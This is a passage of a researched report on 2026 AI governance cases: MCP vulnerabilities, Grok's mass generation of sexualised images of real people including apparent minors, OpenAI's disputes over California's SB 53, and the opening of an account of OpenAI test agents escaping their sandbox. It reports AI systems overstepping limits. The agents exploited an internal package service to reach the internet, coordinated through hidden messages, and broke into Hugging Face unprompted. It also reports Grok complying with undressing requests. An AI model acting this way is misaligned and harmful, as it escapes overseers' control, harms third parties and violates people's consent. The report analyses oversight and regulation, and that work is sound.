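Most of the 150 million downloads are of three packages: Anthropic's Python kit (73 million), LiteLLM (57 million) and FastMCP (22 million). Installing FastMCP normally downloads the Python kit as well, so the total probably counts some installations twice. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly. An application is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence its settings, which download counts don't measure.

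Some coverage claimed more than OX did. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* claims in its title that attackers can run commands on every downstream application without logging in, but OX's list includes flaws that only a logged-in user could exploit.

The flaws are real despite the exaggeration. Some vendors released patches, and Anthropic confirmed the behaviour that OX complained about. Vendors also have an incentive to call a behaviour intended, because doing so spares them a repair and a CVE under their own name.

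### What has changed in MCP since

In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers said they had "helped patch numerous projects", and SecurityWeek reported more than ten patched vulnerabilities. As of August 2026, OX's own list of ten flaws in particular products marked only three as patched, in LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT, though OX may not have kept the list up to date. Anthropic's visible response was to add to its security guidance a recommendation to use such connections with caution.

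Anthropic may not have been able to change the MCP standard alone. According to *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE*, on the blog practiceoverflow, a Linux Foundation group took over MCP's governance in December 2025, a month before OX's report. The blog also says the group postponed a fix to the protocol and prioritized permissions and audit records, but this claim still needs a better source.

The MCP project released a major revision of the protocol on 28 July 2026. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri credit the revision with removing several old risks, including one that let attackers take over a session, but say it makes developers entirely responsible for building critical security boundaries. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026), Kale, who builds systems on MCP, also sees enforcement moving from the protocol to developers.

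The October patches dealt with network connections and did not affect servers that run only locally, which are the focus of OX's complaint. However, the Model Context Protocol project's security group lists the isolation of local programs among the subjects it covers.

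## Grok's image editing: a risk assessment the law required

FireTail and OX Security reported their findings to vendors in private, but users of X found the weakness in Grok's image editing in the last days of 2025 and exploited it in public. They asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children, and it often complied.

Unlike Uber in Arizona, xAI's social network X had a legal duty in both the European Union and the United Kingdom to assess the risks of its service in advance. Regulators in both places are investigating whether it did.

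### What users did with Grok

Grok has a public account on X. When users asked it to alter an image, it posted the result for everyone to see. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests surged. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Some of the women in the images were celebrities, while others appeared to be ordinary users.

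Three groups examined samples of the images. The table combines the Times' results with those of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and those in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
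|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| CCDH | The same 20,000 | Sexualised images of likely children | 0.5% (101 images) | 23,338 |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | Images with people in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

All three used AI models to sort the images, and the Times' reporters also checked a selection by hand. The CCDH's definition is broad enough to include anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would count. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the CCDH also did not look at users' prompts, so it could not distinguish an altered photograph of a real person from a picture of an invented one. Its 3 million is therefore not a count of people undressed without their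 consent. The CCDH is not a disinterested party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research, but the Times counted more narrowly and still found well over a million.

The estimate for children is based on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and guessing ages from pictures adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics found that 2% of its sample showed people who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes images that were not sexual.

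Some of the worst images may not have appeared on X. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse online, found topless images of girls on a dark web forum and judged them unlawful, according to NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026). Forum users said Grok had made the images.

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing and said it would block such requests in places where the images are illegal (RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026)). Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's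 own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still available on X.

### The duty to look first

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on very large online platforms, and X has been one since April 2023. Every year, such a platform must assess the systemic risks of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take measures to reduce them. It must also assess these risks before deploying a function likely to have a critical impact on them. An independent auditor checks whether the platform complies with the Act. The platform sends its assessment to the European Commission and later publishes a version from which it may remove confidential material.

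The UK's Online Safety Act requires services like X to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to update it before making a significant change. This duty took effect in March 2025, when Grok had already been part of X for months.

### What the Commission asked

The Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the questions are:

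- whether X diligently assessed the systemic risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being
- whether X reduced those risks
- whether X produced a separate risk assessment of the Grok functions that had a critical impact on its risk profile, and sent it to the Commission before deploying them
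- whether X assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender systems, which choose the posts that people see

The last question extends a 2023 investigation and now includes X's announced switch to a Grok-based recommender. If the Commission proves these failures, X will have broken the DSA's rules on assessing risk (Articles 34(1) and (2)), reducing it (Article 35(1)) and reporting (Article 42(2)), according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

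The Commission has said that the risks "seem to have materialised", but that doesn't settle whether X assessed them. Whether X submitted a separate report should be the easiest question to answer, because the report was supposed to go to the Commission, which must know whether it received one. X could reply that it had no reason to expect a critical impact. That defence is hard to make for a tool that let anybody alter a stranger's photograph and post it publicly, but the legal test is what was likely beforehand, so the Commission can't rely only on what happened in January.

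### What Ofcom asked

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, received a reply by its deadline of 9 January and opened an investigation on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) set out six questions. The right-hand column shows their status in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which is about the company that provides X.

| Did X... | Position in October 2026 |
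|---|---|
| assess the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, and update the assessment before any significant change? | Open |
| take appropriate steps to keep people from seeing the most serious illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material? | Open |
| take down illegal content swiftly once it knew about it? | Open |
| have regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law? | Open |
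| assess the risk to children, and update the assessment before any significant change? | Set aside, no finding |
| use highly effective age checks to keep children from seeing pornography? | Set aside, no finding |

Ofcom set aside the questions about children after it found a fault in X's age checks. In certain circumstances, accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could open pornography behind an age gate. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom then chose to concentrate on illegal content and made no finding on the age checks, though it may return to X's duties to protect children if new information emerges.

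Ofcom (2026) also said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It explained in February that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the bot, it doesn't search the web for its answers and it can't produce pornography. A chatbot that can produce pornography needs age checks. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI, including whether Grok had appropriate safeguards against making harmful images from personal data.

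### Three annual reports without Grok

The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the DSA by the time the images spread, and that none of them mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. Her article, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarises her forthcoming study.

The third report covers July 2024 to June 2025, so X could not have described the events of the following winter. But Grok had been part of X since 2024 and already let users generate images. X (2025) listed the platform's features as posts, Community Notes, Spaces, Communities, X Live and its paid subscription.

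Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, which the DSA also covers. X might argue that Grok is a separate product and that X's report only had to cover the social network. Vergnolle's argument seems strongest for the Grok account on X, since it took requests from X's users and posted its answers there. It is harder to make for the standalone app.

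She also criticises what X wrote about children in its reports, which treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item", reasoning that its controls were managing it. However, her claim that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse goes beyond the evidence. The CCDH estimated the number of sexualised images that likely showed children, and not every such image meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

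X says publicly that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that it has added safeguards. According to *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh's article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, it also blamed users for the prompts they typed. In its 2025 report, X wrote that all products "go through safety checks" before deployment, and that it had a process for identifying functions likely to have a critical impact, as the DSA requires. If so, Grok should have been checked before deployment. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a system card, so outsiders had little evidence from either company about what any such checks had found.

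X may have assessed Grok without publishing the assessment. If so, it could show the assessment to both regulators, who would then have to ask whether X had anticipated the danger and what it did about it. If X never assessed Grok, it skipped an evaluation that would have been quick to start, since a tester could have typed the same requests that users typed in December.

### Penalties and progress

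Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Under the DSA, the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

By October 2026 Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case against X and invite a response. It was still gathering evidence and aimed to publish an update before the end of the year. When Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, the Commission had not decided its case either.

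Ofcom had warned in February that such cases typically take months. The Commission's record suggests a longer wait. It has preliminarily found breaches of the DSA 20 times but has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. One was X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025 for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and denying data to researchers. The Commission says its decisions need careful proof because they have to survive in court.

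### Why a missing assessment is easier to prove

A regulator enforcing a duty to be safe has to decide how safe a platform must be. No filter stops every abusive request on a network with hundreds of millions of users, so a platform can always say that its safeguards were reasonable and that determined people got around them. The regulator then has to identify better safeguards and show that the company could have used them without blocking too much lawful speech.

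When the law requires a risk assessment, a regulator can start by asking for the document and checking whether it exists and when it was written. The Commission can establish a failure to assess without proving that an assessment would have prevented any of the images, whereas the families suing OpenAI have to show that fuller testing would have made a difference to a particular person. A regulator can also ask for the document before anyone gets hurt, though in this case both regulators opened their investigations after the images had spread.

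The advantage shrinks once a company produces an assessment. X said it identified the risks that its service creates, listed its controls, and then rated the risk that remained. On this basis it rated most areas low or medium. Such ratings depend heavily on how effective a company assumes its controls are, and it can assume they work fully without anyone having tried to defeat them. It can also leave a product out, define a risk so narrowly that the worst case falls outside it, or repeat last year's answer.

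An assessment has to be "diligent" in the EU and "suitable and sufficient" in the UK, so a bad one can be a breach. But to prove this, a regulator has to argue about the assessment's quality, which is nearly as hard as arguing about safety. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary view that Meta had not properly analysed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It cited evidence that the risk had stayed largely the same across Meta's first four annual reports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. The Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024, and Meta can still contest the findings.

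Outsiders could catch weak assessments sooner if they could read them in full. A journalist asked the Commission for X's first report in 2023 and was still dissatisfied after X published a redacted version. The Commission refused even to consider which parts it could release, arguing that disclosure would presumably harm its own investigation and X's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) called this maladministration, but the Commission did not accept her recommendation. Researchers have also had trouble getting data for their own assessments. In June 2025, six months before the images spread, AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to help detect accounts that promoted tools for undressing people. X refused, saying the group had not shown a link to systemic risks in the EU.

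### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate content without the consent of the person shown. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and those that a provider puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second part matters for Grok, which has many other uses. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

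A provider now needs working safeguards against such images, not only a risk assessment, and it will probably have to try to bypass those safeguards itself to know whether they work. It is still unsettled how effective they must be, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). People can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they had assessed the risk of nudification apps spreading through their services.

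Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

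## GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra: whether OpenAI followed its own rules under California law

EU and UK lawmakers required X to assess the risks of its service. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, instead requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The Midas Project, which also questioned Google about Deep Think, has since accused OpenAI of breaking the law twice. Its February complaint was about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its September complaint was about risk ratings missing from the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it complied both times.

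### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law, and the table summarises its main duties.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
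|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Write it, publish it and comply with it; review it every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All covered developers | Publish it no later than the model's release, if they like as part of a system card |
| Internal-use summaries | Large developers | Send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from using models in-house, by default every three months |
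| Incident reports | All covered developers | Tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Honest statements | All covered developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk; large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their frameworks |
| Whistleblower protection | All covered developers | Do not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law; large developers must also provide an anonymous channel |

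A large developer must summarise in its transparency report the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harms people one at a time, as the families suing over GPT-4o allege, falls outside this definition.

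A framework has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the risks of using a model inside the company, but it only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, called this very light-touch and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

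A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a statement it forbids faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project can complain publicly about OpenAI but can't sue for one itself.

The bill followed SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Legislators weakened the new bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also made assessments of internal use confidential.

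### What "High" capability was supposed to trigger

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations, which cover competition puzzles, flaws in real web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had no definitive evidence that it had.

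OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the consequences of a High rating. Its table lists the threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards for each level of each capability. This is a shortened version of the row for High cyber capability.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
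| Associated risk | Many more cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; help for cyber defence |

A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards in place, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

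OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability came together with long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations (tests of related abilities), and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

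OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for the safeguards report that the framework requires. The monitoring ran asynchronously, so it could not stop a harmful action as it happened. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the requirement applied.

### How well each reading fits the text

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column on risks. In the column on safeguards, OpenAI attached a different condition to the misalignment safeguards, large-scale internal use of the model, and did not add autonomy as a second condition.

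Another part of the framework also counts against OpenAI's reading. The framework lists long-range autonomy in a table of capabilities that OpenAI was still researching, and the response given there is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. This most naturally means that a model with both long-range autonomy and a High rating needs such a report. Since that rule already covers the combination, the separate line under cybersecurity would add little if it applied only to the same case.

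OpenAI's better argument is that a model doesn't need safeguards against escape or sabotage if it can't act alone for long enough to do either. Under the framework, staff first identify plausible ways that a risk could lead to severe harm in a given deployment, and then choose safeguards to address them. The framework also calls its list of safeguards "guidelines", though each item in the row begins with "Require" or "Contribute".

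OpenAI's framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of five claims that could serve as safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI could therefore have met the requirement by arguing, in a safeguards report, that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. The report would have needed evidence of how well the safeguard worked, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to judge whether that was sufficient. OpenAI instead interprets the framework as not requiring a report at all when a model lacks this autonomy.

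The evidence for the claim was thin. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line. CAISI, which tested the model before release, observed it making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. CAISI's experts had set the tasks, so this doesn't prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but it isn't reassuring. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

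Because OpenAI could not rule out High cyber capability, it took the precaution of assuming the model had it. It did not take the same precaution with long-range autonomy, which it concluded the model lacked even though it could not properly measure it.

Several outsiders rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same view. Calvin isn't neutral, because Encode sponsored SB 53. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more useful evidence because it dates from April 2025, before anyone had a stake in the answer. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added the word "probably", so an outside reader had understood the row much as the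 Midas Project did, with some doubt.

The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. The attorney general and a court would have to decide whether OpenAI breached SB 53, and the attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. OpenAI's openness about its interpretation would help it against a charge of misleading the public, because SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The law has no such excuse for a developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

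OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the row before the release. SB 53 would then have required OpenAI only to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four categories of risk, and for three of them it describes tiers 1 to 3, with 3 the most dangerous.

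The Midas Project checked the system cards for the models that followed: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group found no tier for any category and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with specific regulations.

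OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, and for some risks a reader can convert one rating into the other.

| Category | Tiers in the newer framework | Closest rating in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Tier 2 closely matches High, and Tier 3 closely matches Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | The same, but only for biological and chemical weapons |
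| Harmful manipulation | None; the approach is "exploratory" | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Partial: it rates a model's ability to speed up AI research |

Leaving out the label "Tier 3" withheld very little information from the public. For example, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and that rating is defined in almost the same words as Tier 3 for cyber offence.

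A model's loss-of-control tier, however, cannot be inferred from its cyber rating. Tier 2 describes a model that does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At Tier 3, nobody watching the model could rule out that it was escaping control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of this risk. Readers also had the most reason to want this rating, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment two months before Astra's release.

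OpenAI can point out that it never explicitly promised to publish tiers. Under its framework, the company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. The framework doesn't specify which details. This wording is looser than Forlini's description of the framework as committing OpenAI to assign every new model a tier in each category.

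However, the complaint doesn't depend on the word "tier", because OpenAI also wrote, without that qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of each catastrophic-risk assessment it makes under its framework, including the results, by the time of release. OpenAI therefore owed the public a summary if it assessed Astra for loss of control, and apparently departed from its framework if it didn't. Its best answer would be to point to a published summary, perhaps under another heading, but it did not do so in its statement to Fortune.

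The Midas Project's finding describes the system cards as of 14 September, eleven days after Astra's launch, and OpenAI may have added tiers since. Adding them late would inform the public but wouldn't settle whether OpenAI met the deadline, which was the day of release.

### Why vague promises are safer to make

The attorney general can check whether a developer followed a precise rule, such as xAI's 50% limit on lying, but a developer that writes a loose rule can usually argue that it complied. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its framework but not for promising little in it, as long as the framework covers the ten subjects.

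In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating comes with a list of required safeguards, and a Critical rating can require a halt to development. The tier tables in its Frontier Governance Framework contain descriptions and examples but no safeguards. In that second framework, OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from outside experts. It also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

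The change of document may also have changed what the state can enforce. In February, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. OpenAI now says it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If a court accepts that distinction, OpenAI could break the stricter framework without breaking SB 53, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about it.

Even the stricter framework leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude, as their title puts it, that "The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation." The framework's text supports this conclusion. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the company may lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

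Anthropic, which supported SB 53, also keeps two documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect, to comply with it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, found that this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while Anthropic's more detailed policy remains voluntary. She expects companies that write their own rules to converge on the weakest ones. Her prediction looks plausible, since two competitors have each put their loosest commitments in the document that the state can enforce.

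But companies can have good reasons to be cautious about legal promises. Nobody has a well-established test for harmful manipulation, and a company that committed to a bad one might have to keep running it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is stronger because it doesn't prescribe specific standards, since the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set the best ones. Publication has also been useful, because it allowed The Midas Project to build both complaints by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it later published.

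The size of the penalty makes the incentive harder to judge. Gallagher calls $1 million little deterrent for a company then valued at $730 billion. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so the three releases without tiers might amount to three violations, or to twelve if each missing category counts separately. Even $12 million would not hurt OpenAI much, but a finding that it had broken a safety law probably would. Customers, juries and other states could all use that finding against the company, which is enough reason for its lawyers to prefer loose wording.

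### Why the law did not reach the July attack

When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 did not require the company to report the incident. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

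- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Three of these require actual harm, and no account of the attack describes any deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. Only deception could plausibly have applied, but getting out of a sandbox isn't necessarily deceptive. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, though that exclusion may not have covered the attack, because OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception. Even then, a developer would have nothing to report unless it decided that its model had been deceptive and that catastrophe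 had become materially more likely.

Legislators had narrowed this part of the bill late in the process by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, says Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law.

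The transparency report would not have helped either. A developer must publish one when it deploys a model, but SB 53 defines deployment as making the model available to third parties for purposes other than development or evaluation. A model still being tested inside the company therefore doesn't require a report. Large developers must send California summaries of the risks from internal use, but those are confidential.

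The duty to follow a framework also covers a company's internal use of its models. After the attack, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had the required misalignment safeguards for internal use, reviving the February dispute, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's reading of its framework would be a weaker defense here, because the state's complaint describes an attack lasting about two and a half days, and it is hard to argue that agents capable of that lack long-range autonomy.

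SB 53 leaves other legal duties in force, so California could still sue over the attack. It sued in November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had opposed. It was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger security throughout development, to prevent models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

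Constantin reports that OpenAI would count a model's conduct as a serious incident if it could defeat another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential data. This definition is broader than the present law in one respect, because nobody would have to be hurt. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which California alleges also happened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It might also not cover an agent that destroyed another company's data without exposing anything confidential.

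As reported, OpenAI's proposal would not change who writes the rules or who checks them. Gallagher argues that outside audits alone wouldn't be enough, because an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will find that it complied. She wants minimum standards that the companies don't write themselves, and points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, under which governments would define the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Either approach would answer part of Ball's objection, since legislators would not have to write technical rules.

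On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* defends the law as a first step. It argues that acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting leaves people exposed, so a law that produces evidence about AI risks is worth having in the meantime. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims.

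The paper recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also identifies choices the state has to make early, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. Requiring more detailed frameworks would address the problem of vague promises most directly.

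So far, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The state receives summaries and incident reports that the companies write, and whistleblowers can go to the attorney general. Legislators removed the audits, and the law's text gives no official the power to inspect a model or rerun a test. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, as he did when he subpoenaed OpenAI in October, but that was three months after the attack.

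From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Because the state decided that the attack on Hugging Face was not a critical safety incident, the office does not have to include it in the first summary.

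## The Hugging Face attack: dangerous tests run without enough containment

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The harm came from the evaluation itself, whereas GPT-4o and Grok were already on the market when people complained of harm. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California sued over it on 16 November under older and broader laws.

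On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and three outside researchers who had spent six days at its offices published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave the tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and to a research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

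OpenAI's products include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI switched them off for the test to see what the models could do without them. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow and gave them lighter instructions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test.

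Developers have a good reason to turn off refusals when they want an accurate result, but they can still monitor the agent. A program that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person when something looks wrong doesn't lower the agent's score. OpenAI had such monitoring, but had used it mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research tests. The company estimates that the system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but the estimate suggests that the company could have caught the problem without making the test less realistic.

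Containment therefore depended mostly on the sandbox. It blocked direct access to the internet, but the agents could download software packages from a shared internal service. They found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

### How the test became an attack

The dates below come from OpenAI's report, except for the time Hugging Face cut off access, which Dubach takes from Hugging Face's timeline.

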